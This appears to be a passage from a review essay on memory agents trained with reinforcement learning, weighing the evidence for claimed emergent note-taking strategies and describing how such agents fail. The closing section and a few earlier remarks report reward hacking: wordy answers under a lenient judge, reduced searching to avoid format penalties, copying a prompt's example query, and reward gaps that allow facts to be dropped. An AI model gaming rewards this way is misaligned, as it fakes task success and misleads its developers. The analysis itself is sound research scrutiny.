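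Memory-R2 also applies its rule against silent loss to the training data. When gpt-oss-120b writes a target update, it has to follow an "information preservation invariant". For example, an entry about drinking two cups of coffee every morning becomes one about drinking one cup "instead of two, after noticing jitters". The agent gets more reward for reproducing such entries, but only for the parts that the keywords cover. If no keyword covers "instead of two", the agent can drop the old amount without losing reward.

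Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on edits with HaluMem, a benchmark that scores updates separately from answers:

| Model | Correct updates | Omitted updates | Extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 25.4% → 38.9% | 73.8% → 60.6% | 65.1 → 79.6 |
| 8B | 31.8% → 41.5% | 67.4% → 57.9% | 68.0 → 80.7 |

This is better evidence about editing than anything in the Memory-R2 paper, because it compares the same agent's updates before and after reinforcement learning. The agents made more of the updates they should have, and wrong updates stayed below 1%. But even after training on explicit targets, both models omitted well over half of the expected updates. Zep, a commercial system without this training, got 47.3% right. Some of the gains may come from familiarity, since Zhang and colleagues used HaluMem's method to generate their invented people.

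The agents may omit so many updates because they seldom search for existing entries. An agent can't update an old entry it hasn't found. On LoCoMo, the untrained 8-billion-parameter agent made about two searches per 100 entries, and the trained one made 13. A tenth of the total reward is for retrieving the right existing entries, so the reward encouraged this increase in searching.

### Uni-Mem follows an entry through its updates

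Uni-Mem (October 2026) uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to edit the memory bank and to search it when a question arrives. Xia and colleagues alternate between training the two skills. To score the edits, they skip the agent's own search and give the answering model the entries that came from the relevant part of the conversation, so a failed search doesn't lower the score of a good edit.

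Uni-Mem also addresses a problem in Memory-R2, where the agent could delete entries without penalty. It records which edits touched each entry. If the agent creates an entry at step 5, updates it at step 12 and deletes it at step 20, all three steps share the score of the question that depended on that entry.

This only partly fixes the problem, because a step's reward is the sum of its scores. Suppose the messages at step 20 have one question of their own, which every attempt gets right. An attempt that leaves the old entry alone earns 1. An attempt that edits the entry is also scored on the old question, so it earns 2 if it keeps the old answer intact and 1 if it deletes that answer. In this case, the formula rewards careful updates but doesn't penalize a harmful edit relative to no edit.

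In the ablations, sharing credit along these chains raised the judge score from 80.72 to 80.99. When the model had first imitated GPT-5.4, the score rose from 88.06 to 88.80. These gains equal three and eight more correct answers out of about 1,100, too few to tell whether sharing credit changed how the agent edits. Giving each step its own credit, instead of one score for the whole attempt, had a clearer effect. After imitation, ordinary GRPO raised the score by only 0.5 points, and step-level credit added another 3.0.

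Xia and colleagues don't count operations either, but they do test the notes. They let the untrained model search two memory banks, one it had built and one the fully trained agent had built. The trained agent's bank raised the score from 76.58 to 84.76. Nearly two-thirds of the additional correct answers were to questions about time, which make up only about a fifth of the test. The trained agent evidently got much better at recording when things happened.

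The prompt had told it to. It requires absolute dates and includes an example of turning "on Monday" into "9 May, 2022". Imitation also seems to have done more than reinforcement learning to teach the habit. Accuracy on questions about time was 57.8% for the untrained model and 77.2% after it had imitated GPT-5.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 86.1%. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning reached only 62.9%. (These figures include any improvement in searching.)

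In the one published example of an edit, both the trained and the untrained agent have wrongly recorded that a woman named Jolene is married. When she corrects this, the trained agent finds the false entry and updates it, while the untrained agent adds a new entry that contradicts the old one. The trained agent's edit is better, but it is also what the prompt requires, since Xia and colleagues reserve updates for explicit corrections. The harness also rejects any edit made without searching first. Under Memory-R2's instructions, a manager would delete the false entry instead, and if it copied the worked example about Samy, it would keep no record of whether Jolene is married.

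## How well the claims of emergent strategies are supported

Claims of emergent strategies rest on very different kinds of evidence. From weaker to stronger, these are higher task scores, selected transcripts, comparisons with an untrained model in the same harness, counts of a behaviour before and after training, repeated training runs, and experiments that change the notes to see whether the answers change. The ranking is rough because each kind tests something different. Counts can show that training changed a behaviour, but testing whether the behaviour helps requires changing the notes. Repeating the training run makes either finding more trustworthy.

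### What a higher score leaves open

A higher score on new tasks shows that training improved the whole system, but the gain may come from better answering, searching or formatting rather than from better notes.

*MemLife* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a gain in accuracy can easily be mistaken for better memory. In its system, one model turns long recordings from wearable cameras into text notes, and a second model, the reader, searches the notes to answer questions. Training only the reader, with a reward for correct answers, raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.1% on a benchmark close to the training data, although the notes did not change. The reader had learned to answer after a single search, and its accuracy on a second benchmark with much longer recordings fell from 52.8% to 49.8%.

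A score can also rise when the proposed mechanism isn't working. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that decides when and how much an unchanged language model retrieves from memory. They argue that a stuck agent should search again with a different query. But in their question-answering tests, the controller's inputs about the agent's progress stayed constant, so it couldn't detect a stuck agent. In one set-up with GPT-4.1-mini, adding the controller still raised the score from 66.5% to 71.5% on TriviaQA and from 21.2% to 22.4% on GAIA. An agent with no memory scored 69.5% on TriviaQA, so the controller may have helped there mainly by retrieving less.

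Better formatting is often a likely explanation for what looks like a new strategy. In *BetaMem* (2026), which describes a memory for robots, training made more of the model's updates follow the memory store's rules, so the software discarded less of what the model wrote. More facts can then reach the memory even if the model's judgement of what to store hasn't changed. Some of the growth in Mem-α's notes may have the same cause.

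*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains only the memory manager, the model that writes the notes, so its gains can't come from a better answering model. The paper criticises Memory-R1 for mixing the effects of a better manager and a better answering model. That criticism is fair for Memory-R1's full score, but Memory-R1 also reports a test of the trained manager with an untrained answering model. Before reinforcement learning, the Hy-Memory model learns each memory system's format by imitating a larger model's word choices, so a drop in malformed output should explain less of the gain from reinforcement learning.

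Their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that second stage, though. Their model averaged 55.49% across four memory systems and Claude Opus 5 averaged 54.62%, but the two models differ in far more than memory training.

### In defence of transcripts

Most published claims about strategies come from transcripts that the developers selected. There is a reasonable case for this, because a transcript shows the circumstances of a decision, which an average leaves out, and researchers have to read some transcripts before they know what to count. One genuine transcript is also enough to show that a trained agent can use a strategy.

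*AtomMem* probably makes the best use of examples. It shows three moments from a question-answering task. When the documents are irrelevant, the agent records in its scratchpad (an entry it always sees) that it has found nothing, and stores only background that might matter. When it finds one of the facts it needs, it stores that fact and searches its memory for the missing one. When it has all the facts, it works out the answer and overwrites entries it no longer needs. The paper also counts each operation, but a rise in updates per step couldn't show that the agent updated entries just when it had finished with them.

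The transcripts don't establish how often the agent behaves this way, whether it did so before training, or whether the behaviour improved its answers. Developers naturally choose clear examples, and a clear example looks the same whether the behaviour is a habit or an occasional accident. Memory-R1 and Mem-α also print the untrained model's output on the same input, which helps, but the developers still chose the input.

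A small random sample would be much better, and it need not take much work. Xiong and colleagues checked one of their rewards by having a person compare the original video with 50 passages that a model had flagged as unsupported. The person agreed with the model on 39. The same effort would be enough to estimate roughly how often Memory-R1's manager merges entries correctly, or how often MEM1 separates its notes by question.

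It also helps to check whether a printed example comes from an actual run. Jiang and colleagues clearly label theirs as "schematic examples of the intended behavior, not recorded evaluation traces". Some of the tool calls printed in AgeMem don't match its tool definitions, and a similar label would have helped there.

### Memory-R1's design without the training

Running an untrained model in the same harness can show that a habit existed before training. But an untrained model that keeps breaking the format may seem to lack a habit that it would reveal if its output were valid.

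*Fortunate Recall*, from September 2026, has the largest published count of operations under Memory-R1's design. Its reimplementation used GPT-4.1-mini, without any memory training, as both the manager and the answering model. The manager processed 1,400 conversations with 40 invented people:

| Operation | Count | Share of all operations | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 5,083 | 7.8% | 72% |
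| Update | 1,121 | 1.7% | 16% |
| Delete | 809 | 1.2% | 12% |
| Leave unchanged | 58,398 | 89.3% | – |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The manager receives up to 15 old entries with each batch of facts and has to return the complete list with a label on every entry, so an old entry unrelated to the new facts would also count as "unchanged". *Fortunate Recall* interprets the 89.3% as a sign that the manager correctly recognised most facts as already stored, but it may mainly reflect the length of the list, in which case the shares in the last column are more informative. More than a quarter of the changes were updates or deletions, so an untrained model uses both operations fairly often under this design.

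This is a useful baseline for the prompt and the set of operations, so anyone who reports that a trained manager often updates entries has to explain why the instructions alone wouldn't produce this behavior.

The GPT-4.1-mini experiment doesn't test the trained policy, because it didn't include one. GPT-4.1-mini is also much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Memory-R1 trained, and the conversations are different. Subtracting these figures from the trained LLaMA manager's operation counts, if someone counted them, therefore wouldn't give the effect of training. That would require running the trained and untrained LLaMA models on the same conversations.

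*Fortunate Recall* sometimes blurs this distinction. One passage concludes that "learned DELETE operations provide negligible downstream protection" against plans the user has called off, although nobody had trained the manager to delete anything. The paper attributes such failures to missing operations, which no reward could create. That explanation is convincing for an appointment that expires, since none of the four operations is triggered by the passage of time. But a manager can already delete a cancelled plan, and testing an untrained manager can't show whether training would teach it to do so.

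*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) suggests that agents are cautious about rewriting memories even without memory training. In its experiments, agents solving a stream of puzzles could keep, delete or consolidate records of past episodes. By default they kept them, and they did better than agents that had to consolidate. A trained memory manager that seldom deletes old entries may therefore have had that tendency before training.

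### Counts before and after training

Counting a behaviour in the same model before and after training can show that training changed its frequency, but the count needs a sensible denominator. For example, MemAct's smaller model pruned its context more often after training largely because it also searched more.

A change in frequency also doesn't mean that the behaviour became useful. In *AtomMem*, the agent deleted entries more often as training progressed, but removing deletion lowered scores on three question-answering benchmarks by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 to 7.2 for removing updating. An action can become more frequent without helping much when training gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit.

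*AtomMem* also reports that when the number of memory entries was limited, the frequencies of the memory operations followed different trends, and updating and deleting became more important. This is some of the better evidence that training adapts memory use to the task, because a general drift towards using more tools should have looked much the same with and without the limit. It doesn't show that the agent discovered updating or deleting, since the designers supplied both operations.

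Counts from the trained agent alone are much weaker evidence that training produced a strategy. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), a trained agent used its memory bank in all 952 of the attempts examined on one benchmark, and in 92.2% of them it never searched the original text. Training may have taught it to rely on its notes, but the untrained agent might have done the same, and only the same count for that agent would show whether it did.

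### Running the experiment again

Reinforcement learning involves a lot of chance, so a habit may appear in one training run and not in the next. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether the method reliably produces the habit, but it would not reveal a problem common to all the runs, such as a prompt that suggests the habit.

Results can vary between runs even without retraining. *Fortunate Recall* ran its memory system three times on the same 280 questions, and the system answered between 125 and 131 correctly. In the first run, the full version gave 72 answers with invented content and a simplified version gave 84. In a second run, the figures were 75 and 76, so most of the difference disappeared. The paper reports this failure to replicate and withdraws that part of its claim for the benchmark. Several gains discussed earlier, such as those from MemAct's choice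 of timing and Uni-Mem's credit for linked edits, are no larger than this variation between runs.

*Lessons from Luck* (Ye et al., 2026) repeated runs of two methods in which agents improve by writing notes for themselves, and found that the results varied widely and depended on the order of the tasks. With such methods, one early note can affect everything that follows, and the same is true of a memory bank that grows over hundreds of edits. This makes Memory-R2's three runs useful. Their F1 scores differed little, but two managers with the same F1 score could edit their memories quite differently.

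Other teams have also rebuilt or rerun some of the systems. For comparison, *AtomMem* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with MemAgent's method, instead of the original Qwen2.5, and asked it up to ten questions at once. It answered 76.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with 200 documents and 71.1% with 800, so the method evidently still works with a different base model and a harder task. The reimplementation of MEM1 by Lidayan and colleagues and the rerun of Memory-R2 for Uni-Mem are also useful checks on the original scores. But all three comparisons measure performance, and an agent that takes notes in another way could match MemAgent's scores.

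### Swapping notes between answering models

To tell whether training improved the notes or the answering, researchers can save notes from a trained and an untrained writer, then test each set with a trained and an untrained answering model. If the trained writer's notes raise the score for both answering models, the notes have improved. If only switching to the trained answering model raises the score, training the writer probably contributed little.

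Memory-R1's ablations in effect fill all four cells, although its developers don't present them this way. Xiong and colleagues ran the same comparison explicitly, on two benchmarks:

| Notes | Answering model | Memory-R1, LoCoMo | MemLife, SuperMemory-VQA | MemLife, EgoLifeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 47.82 | 56.50 | 52.80 |
| Trained | Untrained | 59.91 | 60.35 | 56.60 |
| Untrained | Trained | 52.87 | 61.00 | 51.40 |
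| Trained | Trained | 62.74 | 63.08 | 54.20 |

In Memory-R1, the trained manager's notes add 12.1 points with an untrained answering model and 9.9 with a trained one, which is good evidence that training improved the manager's edits. The gains in MemLife are smaller, between 2.1 and 3.9 points, or 13 to 24 questions on benchmarks of 500 and 623 questions. Any one of these four differences could be due to chance, but all are positive. Training the answering model helped on the first benchmark and hurt slightly on the second.

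Swapping one set of notes for another is a clean test only if the same trained answering model reads both. If a team trains a new model for each set, each model may adapt to the notes it practised on. The choice of answering model also affects the size of the measured difference. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tested two answering models on the same stored memories from six untrained systems. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, but the gap between the best and worst was 46.9 points with the stronger model and 31.3 with the weaker one.

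In *Learning What to Remember* (2026), notes from one trained 8-billion-parameter writer helped six different readers, compared with having no notes. With Qwen3-14B as the reader, for example, a score for extracting information from documents rose from 40.0 to 51.3. But an untrained writer's notes might have helped nearly as much, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training.

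MEM1 and MemAgent are harder to test because the same model takes the notes and answers the question. MemAgent's final answer depends only on the question and the last set of notes, so researchers could give those notes to the untrained model and have it answer. MEM1 also chooses its own searches, and better searches give it better material for its notes. To compare note-taking, researchers would have to give the trained and untrained models the same recorded search results. To keep formatting from affecting the comparison, the software should also repair invalid tool calls from either model, and the scoring should accept a correct answer in a full sentence.

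Even when a swap succeeds, we can't tell from it which strategy was learned. The trained notes in MemLife were longer than the untrained ones, at 281 tokens per entry compared with 246 on the first benchmark and 371 compared with 238 on the second. In one example, the trained notes also recorded who had said what, so the reader could find what a person called C had said about the sensors in a pair of AI glasses. The untrained notes attributed C's words to the wearer. The gain could come from the length, the speakers' names or something else, and finding out would require editing the notes.

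### Emptying and scrambling the notes

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents with unchanged models that store either full records of past attempts or short lessons drawn from them. They emptied the stored text, corrupted it, or replaced it with irrelevant text or strings of symbols. The results suggest that reading a memory is not a reliable way to judge it.

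Damaging the full records usually made the agents much worse, but damaging the lessons often made little difference. In ReasoningBank, a framework that gives the agent only lessons, removing them entirely lowered success on all four groups of web tasks. Replacing their text with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols had little effect, so much of the benefit apparently came from having some text in that place, regardless of its content. Similar patterns appeared with stronger models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

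This doesn't transfer directly to the trained systems. A lesson such as "check the filters first" may add nothing to what a strong model already knows, but no model can guess a fact like the month of Priya's surgery. A comparable test in *AtomMem* shows that a trained agent that answers questions from its notes depends on their content. When the software retrieved random entries instead of relevant ones, the agent's average score on three benchmarks fell from 66.5 to 59.1. Without the stored entries it was 57.5, so random entries were hardly better than none. When the scratchpad was removed as well, the score was 21.6.

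That still tests the notes as a whole. To test one strategy, researchers would have to undo it while keeping the facts the same. They could split Memory-R1's merged entry about Buddy and Scout in two, mix MEM1's separate notes into one paragraph, paraphrase the facts that MemAgent copies, or move Mem-α's events into its list of facts. If the answers don't change, the strategy may be real but doesn't help.

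Two other papers use designs that would suit such tests. *Lessons from Luck* compares copies of one model that have the same evidence but differ in one memory item. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers with and without a memory. It judges whether the answer improved and, separately, whether the memory caused the change, since a model can answer the same question differently by chance. Tests that edit notes can also mislead, because a trained model may do badly with an edited note just from never having seen one in that form.

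### The candidate strategies compared

The table applies the four questions from the first section to the strategies the developers emphasise most. "Rewarded" means that the reward included a term for the behaviour itself. A dash means that another column already explains the behaviour.

| Strategy and system | Forced | Instructed | Rewarded | Already present | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
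| Merging related facts, Memory-R1 | No | Yes | No | Not counted | Two examples paired with the untrained model |
| Separate notes per question, MEM1 | No | Partly | No | Not tested | A selected excerpt |
| Copying key facts unchanged, MemAgent | No | Yes | No | Partly | Untrained models following the same procedure |
| Copying key facts unchanged, Memory-R2 | No | Yes | No | Not counted | A measure of missing evidence that can't detect dropped claims |
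| Allocating among stores, Mem-α | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | One paired example, with no counts per store |
| Choosing when to prune, MemAct | No | Yes | Only for staying under the limit | Yes, from imitation | Counts before and after, and a version with a fixed schedule |
| Choosing when to fold, Context-Folding | No | – | Yes | Partly | Counts with and without the penalties |
| Choosing when to summarise, AgeMem | No | – | Yes | Yes | Counts before and after |
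| Choosing when to summarise, Composer | Yes | – | – | – | None needed, since the harness decides |

The behaviours with the best counts are mostly ones that the designers rewarded or taught by example. Tool calls are easy to count, and a team that rewards them has a reason to count them. MEM1's separate notes have the weakest evidence and are the only entry without a clear yes in any column. Someone would have to read the notes to count them.

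Of the strategies that training did not directly reward, MemAgent's copying is the best supported, because untrained models attempted the same task and lost facts much sooner. The prompt asked for copying, so the comparison is evidence only that training made copying more reliable.

The table omits a stronger candidate for an unspecified strategy because Mem-α doesn't claim it. The agent's notes grew during training, although the prompt and the reward favoured short ones, and there are totals from before and after. Removing the reward for valid tool calls and training the agent several times would show whether the growth was a learned response to the questions. This test wouldn't require judging what counts as a merged fact or a well-organised note.

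## Where learned memory policies fail

A trained agent can lose or distort a fact for two reasons. The harness may give it no way to keep the fact, or the agent may have learned to make a poor choice when a better one was available. More training can fix only the second problem. To tell them apart, we can ask whether a model that made the best possible decision at every step would still fail in the same harness.

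### Facts dropped before they matter

MemAgent reads a document once, in order, and can't go back, so it easily loses facts that become relevant only later, as it did with Bill Murray's brother. Shi and colleagues built an agent called ReMemR1 to address this. They give another example, the question of which film's director died first, *Is There Justice?* or *The Barrier of Flames*.

The first chunk includes a short biography of Stuart Paton, a director who died in 1944. MemAgent hasn't yet read that he directed *Is There Justice?*, so it writes only that the text doesn't name the directors. That fact appears two chunks later, when the date is no longer in MemAgent's context. MemAgent then reads that Chris Marker, an unrelated director, died in 2012. For no clear reason, it concludes that Jack Harvey, who directed *The Barrier of Flames*, died before Paton, when Harvey actually died ten years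 later, in 1954.

ReMemR1 keeps every old version of its notes. At each step, the agent can write a search query as well as new notes, and software returns the old version that contains the largest share of the query's words. These are the percentages of correct answers with 50 articles and with 6,400:

| Model and dataset | MemAgent | ReMemR1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, HotpotQA | 81.8 → 75.8 | 82.3 → 80.8 |
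| 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.7 → 44.7 | 63.9 → 50.3 |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 70.3 → 58.8 | 70.9 → 66.1 |
| 3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.4 → 25.9 | 53.5 → 37.8 |

Each test has 128 questions, and at the longest length the 7-billion-parameter model leads by only six or seven of them. But ReMemR1 is ahead at nearly every length on both datasets, so the improvement is probably real.

ReMemR1 answers the question about the two films correctly because it writes down Paton's dates at the first chunk and keeps them in its notes until the end. Its searches of old notes don't appear to have contributed. They return only facts that its current notes already contain, and it keeps asking who directed *The Barrier of Flames* after its notes name Harvey. Shi and colleagues also publish transcripts of two failures, and the searches don't help there either. None of the three transcripts shows the agent recovering a lost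 fact. Searching old notes couldn't have helped MemAgent answer the film question, because it never wrote down Paton's date.

An alternative explanation is that ReMemR1's prompt gives the model a separate place to reason, so remarks about what a chunk lacks don't have to go into the notes. Testing this would require a version with the same prompt and no search. The closest published comparison adds a search of old notes to MemAgent, always using the original question as the query. With the smaller model, this version scores 60.9% on 6,400 HotpotQA articles, only slightly above plain MemAgent, and 53.9% on 1,600 articles, 6 points below it, so access to old notes evidently isn't enough by itself.

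Shi and colleagues also ran a harder test that puts the supporting facts in the reverse of the order needed for reasoning and separates them by more than half of the documents. They report that MemAgent's accuracy drops sharply and that ReMemR1 does far better. This fits the example about Paton, since an agent that records facts before knowing their use would do well with or without a search.

ReMemR1 also raises the total time per question from 1,422 seconds to 1,936, an increase of 36%. Shi and colleagues call the overhead negligible, and the search itself does take less than two seconds even with 6,400 articles, but the model also has to write the queries.

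MemAgent seems to lose facts much less often once it has identified them as relevant. In *When to Memorize and When to Stop*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put all the evidence in the first fifth of each document. The 7-billion-parameter MemAgent answered 79.7% of questions correctly at 112,000 tokens and 80.5% at 896,000, although at the longer length the evidence had to survive more than 140 further rewrites of the memory. With the evidence in the first tenth, the figures were 78.1% and 78.9%. The test rules out a collapse in accuracy but is too small to rule out a modest decline.

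The more serious weakness is therefore that the agent judges relevance too early. The harness contributes to this, because no reader could know at the first chunk that Paton would matter. A careful agent could still keep names and dates that might be useful later, as long as it had room. If a document listed thousands of directors, even that agent would eventually have to guess which ones to keep.

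### Notes that grow when nothing useful arrives

MemAgent's harness requires the agent to rewrite all its notes after every chunk, even if the chunk contains nothing useful. Sheng and colleagues tracked the length of these notes on 512,000-token texts from which the agent had to collect every value belonging to one key. The notes quickly reached their limit of 1,024 tokens. Once the notes are full, MemAgent can add a new fact only by removing something else, as when it cut off the word "Mumbai".

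Sheng and colleagues' own agent, GRU-Mem, makes two extra decisions at each step. It first decides whether the chunk contains useful information. If it outputs "no", the software keeps the old notes unchanged and ignores whatever the model writes next. The agent also decides whether it has enough information to stop reading. In one example, it is looking for a series of young-adult novels with companion books about enslaved worlds. It outputs "no" for chunk 65, records the *Animorphs* series from chunk 66, and stops after finding one of the companion books in chunk 74.

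GRU-Mem's agent rewrites its notes only after a "yes", so it has far fewer chances to lose a fact already in them.

The agent earns 1 point for each correct "yes" or "no" and loses 1 for each wrong one. It also loses 0.75 points for stopping before the last piece of evidence and 0.5 for stopping after it. This reward requires labels showing which chunks contain evidence. These labels are easy to get for documents the researchers assembled themselves, but not for most real documents.

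Sheng and colleagues also trained a version without the reward for the yes-or-no decision. The agent could still decline to update, and was still prompted to when a chunk had nothing useful, but it became much less accurate on chunks without evidence because it tended to update its notes indiscriminately. This is good evidence that training contributes to the problem, since the harness no longer forced the agent to change anything. Perhaps the agent learned that missing evidence leads to a wrong answer, while a needless note rarely does harm in a short training document.

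The effect on accuracy depends heavily on model size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over document lengths, with GRU-Mem reading every document to the end. The last column is calculated from the ten individual tests.

| Version | HotpotQA | Collecting several values | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 7B | 76.1 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| GRU-Mem, 7B | 75.6 | 95.2 | 89.9 |
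| MemAgent, 3B | 63.9 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| GRU-Mem, 3B | 69.0 | 59.5 | 79.5 |

The average gain is about 12 points for the smaller model and 1 point for the larger one. For the larger model, overlong notes mostly waste time. GRU-Mem cuts that model's average time on HotpotQA from 463 seconds to 284 without stopping early. Much of this saving is presumably from shorter notes, because the model has to write its notes even after answering "no".

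Reading on after finding the answer usually wastes time too. When the evidence was in the first fifth of an 896,000-token document, MemAgent took 1,692 seconds and answered 80.5% of questions correctly. GRU-Mem, which could stop early, took 455 seconds and answered 78.1% correctly.

Reading past the point where the agent would have stopped can also lower its accuracy. In one test, the agent has to find the value for one key among many similar ones. The 7-billion-parameter GRU-Mem scored 84.2% when it could stop and 67.5% when the software made it read to the end. Both runs used the same trained model, so the errors must have been introduced after the point where it would have stopped. Oddly, the smaller model did better when it kept reading, scoring 67.1% compared with 58.2%.

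On a test where the agent has to look up several items at once, the ability to stop early lowers the score from 96.4% to 84.1% for the larger model and from 73.9% to 63.8% for the smaller one, presumably because the agent sometimes stops before finding the last item. Sheng and colleagues don't use early stopping when a question asks for every value of a key. Training can't solve this problem, because an agent can't know that it has found every value until it has read everything.

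### Errors stored as facts

An agent can also keep its notes short and stable while recording something false. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) checked individual memory changes for three kinds of error. An omission leaves out important information from the new text, a corruption damages a fact, and a hallucination adds a claim that neither the text nor the existing memory supports. The systems they compared include MemAgent, MEM1, Mem-α and Mem-T, which were all trained with reinforcement learning.

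Examples of memory errors come from MEM1 and Mem-T. One memory places Voltaire in the 17th century, although the text associates him with the 18th. Another omits the dates of a split and a reunification, and a third adds an unsupported claim about a man called John W. Ingram.

*All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports two more errors in Mem-T's notes. In one conversation, "she is 5 years old" refers to Luna, but Mem-T records it as a fact about Deborah. Mem-T also merges a robotics project with a later project on water purifiers, then answers a question using details from the wrong one.

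In ReMemR1's second published failure, an early error stays in the agent's notes even after the agent reads the correct answer. The question asks which other models the maker of the Holden Commodore produces, and the reference answer is "sedan and station wagon". The first chunk lists the cars used in an Australian racing series, including a Ford and a Toyota. The agent misreads this and writes that Holden also makes the Ford Falcon and the Toyota Supra. Two chunks later, it reads about the sedan and the station wagon and adds them to its notes without removing the false claim. Its final answer is the Ford and the Toyota. Searching its old notes would not have helped, because every version repeated the mistake.

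An outcome reward can miss errors like these, as with the Memory-R1 entry that classed cockroaches as reptiles. Yang and colleagues therefore train their agent, TrustMem, with a verifier, a language model that training leaves unchanged. The verifier takes in the new text, the edit and the affected entries. It scores the edit on whether it covers the important information, preserves valid entries and adds only supported claims, and this score is part of the reward. Training also compares the best and worst edits that the agent proposed for the same chunk and memory bank, and trains the agent toward the better one if their scores differ enough. They added this comparison because a verifier may be better at ranking two edits than at scoring each one consistently.

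They report 40.1% fewer omissions than the best competing agent, 79.1% fewer corruptions and 50.0% fewer hallucinations. These are relative reductions, so we can't tell from them how common the errors were. A drop from 10% to 5% and a drop from 1% to 0.5% would both count as 50%. The verifier also rewarded the agent for avoiding these three errors, so some improvement is unsurprising.

HaluMem, a separate benchmark, gives some further support, with TrustMem's F1 score for extracting memories 12.14 points higher than the best competitor's. On the validation tasks from Mem-α, TrustMem averages 66.0 (recalculated from the seven scores), compared with 61.9 for Mem-α. But cleaner edits don't guarantee better answers on every kind of question. On PerLTQA, which asks about personal conversations, TrustMem scores 63.6 and Mem-α 65.9.

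It isn't clear that reinforcement learning causes these errors. None of the comparisons includes the same model before training, and untrained models misread text too. In Uni-Mem's example, both the trained and the untrained agent wrongly recorded that Jolene was married. Most likely, training for correct answers leaves many ordinary mistakes uncorrected.

The harness determines how long a mistake lasts. Once MemAgent has moved on from a chunk, it can no longer check its notes against the original text. AiO-Mem, the agent in *All-in-One Memory*, keeps the original conversation in a searchable store. It writes notes only after it receives a question, adds new notes without overwriting old ones, and attaches the supporting conversation turns to each note. It can still misread a turn, but the original stays in the store, and the agent starts fresh notes for the next question. However, the store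 grows with the history, and the agent has to search it again for every question.

### Skills that stay close to the training questions

The best evidence of weak transfer comes from a table in the appendix of the ReMemR1 paper. Shi and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model in both harnesses, before and after training on HotpotQA. These are the percentages of correct answers with 6,400 articles:

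| Harness | HotpotQA, used in training | 2WikiMultiHopQA, new |
|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 14.1 → 58.8 | 15.6 → 25.9 |
| ReMemR1 | 20.5 → 66.1 | 22.0 → 37.8 |

Before training, the model does about equally badly on HotpotQA and the new dataset, which both require it to combine facts from Wikipedia articles. Training in MemAgent's harness then adds 45 points on HotpotQA but only 10 on the new dataset. Learning to copy reliably should have helped about equally on both, so much of what the model learned must be about which facts HotpotQA's questions tend to need, or how to phrase answers to them.

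ReMemR1 improves more on the new dataset, but the gap between the datasets remains large. Its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA also falls by 15.7 points as the number of articles rises from 50 to 6,400, almost exactly as much as MemAgent's. For the small model, these results seem too weak to support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that their approach gives the agent a "genuine retrieval and reasoning ability" that generalises.

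Conversations are even harder for agents trained on documents or searches. In Wang, Lin and colleagues' comparison on LoCoMo, MemAgent has an F1 score of 33.8 and MEM1 has 25.7, while a simple search of the conversation, without any memory training, scores 41.6. MEM1 also does worse than a model that reads the whole conversation, which scores 31.5.

Such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers set up an agent for a task it wasn't built for. Mem-α's developers measured an average of 20% for MemAgent on their nine test datasets from MemoryAgentBench. Yang and colleagues measured 53.1% on the same nine, about the same as simple search at 53.2% (recalculated from its individual scores). One possible explanation is that in the second comparison MemAgent saw the questions while reading, instead of only a description of the task. If so, most of its apparent failure to transfer came from the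 test setup.

AiO-Mem seems to transfer better. Although it was trained only on LoCoMo, it averages 74.7 on the nine MemoryAgentBench tasks, 8.3 points above the best competitor. But AiO-Mem receives the question before it writes its notes and can search the original text, whereas Mem-α has to build its memory before the question arrives. The harness also works well without training, with an F1 score of 55.8 on LoCoMo compared with 61.0 after training. Testing the untrained policy on MemoryAgentBench would show whether a learned skill transferred or the harness just works well on many tasks.

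The evidence of failure is weaker for other kinds of transfer. The turn limit may explain much of the drop in MEM1's share of correct answers, and Memory-R1's losses on LongMemEval occurred with only one combination of model and training algorithm. So far, little evidence suggests that notes written by a trained model stop working when a different model reads them.

### Earning the reward without improving the memory

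Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to score well in ways its designers didn't intend. The documented cases among trained memory agents are fairly mild. Memory-R1's answers became wordy when a generous judge gave the reward, and MEM1 searched less for a while, apparently to avoid formatting mistakes.

ReMemR1's prompt illustrates the search tool with the query "who's the president of the United States?". In both published failures, the trained agent copies this query word for word, although it is working on a question about Spanish politics in one and Australian cars in the other.

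The agent may copy the example because the reward doesn't penalize useless searches. The agent earns a format score for marking up its output correctly, whatever it searches for. Another term rewards a search that retrieves words from the reference answer, but a useless search scores 0 on that term, which is the minimum. Copying the example is therefore a safe way to produce valid output. Shi and colleagues describe the copying as a collapse of the recall mechanism and don't attribute it to the reward, so this explanation is only plausible.

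They also suggest that the bad query contributed to the wrong answer about Spain, but this is doubtful. The question asked what kind of party two politicians had led, and the agent answered "People's Party" instead of "liberal conservative". It had just read that the People's Party was a liberal conservative party, so it probably misunderstood the question.

The reward for ReMemR1's notes also has a gap. It increases when the notes come to include more of the reference answer's words. In the question about the two directors, the reference answer is *Is There Justice?*, which appears in the question. An agent that wrote that the text doesn't name the director of *Is There Justice?* would receive the full reward, and recording when Paton died would add nothing. Nobody has reported an agent exploiting this, but the reward does little to encourage the agent to keep the kind of fact ReMemR1 was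 built to preserve.

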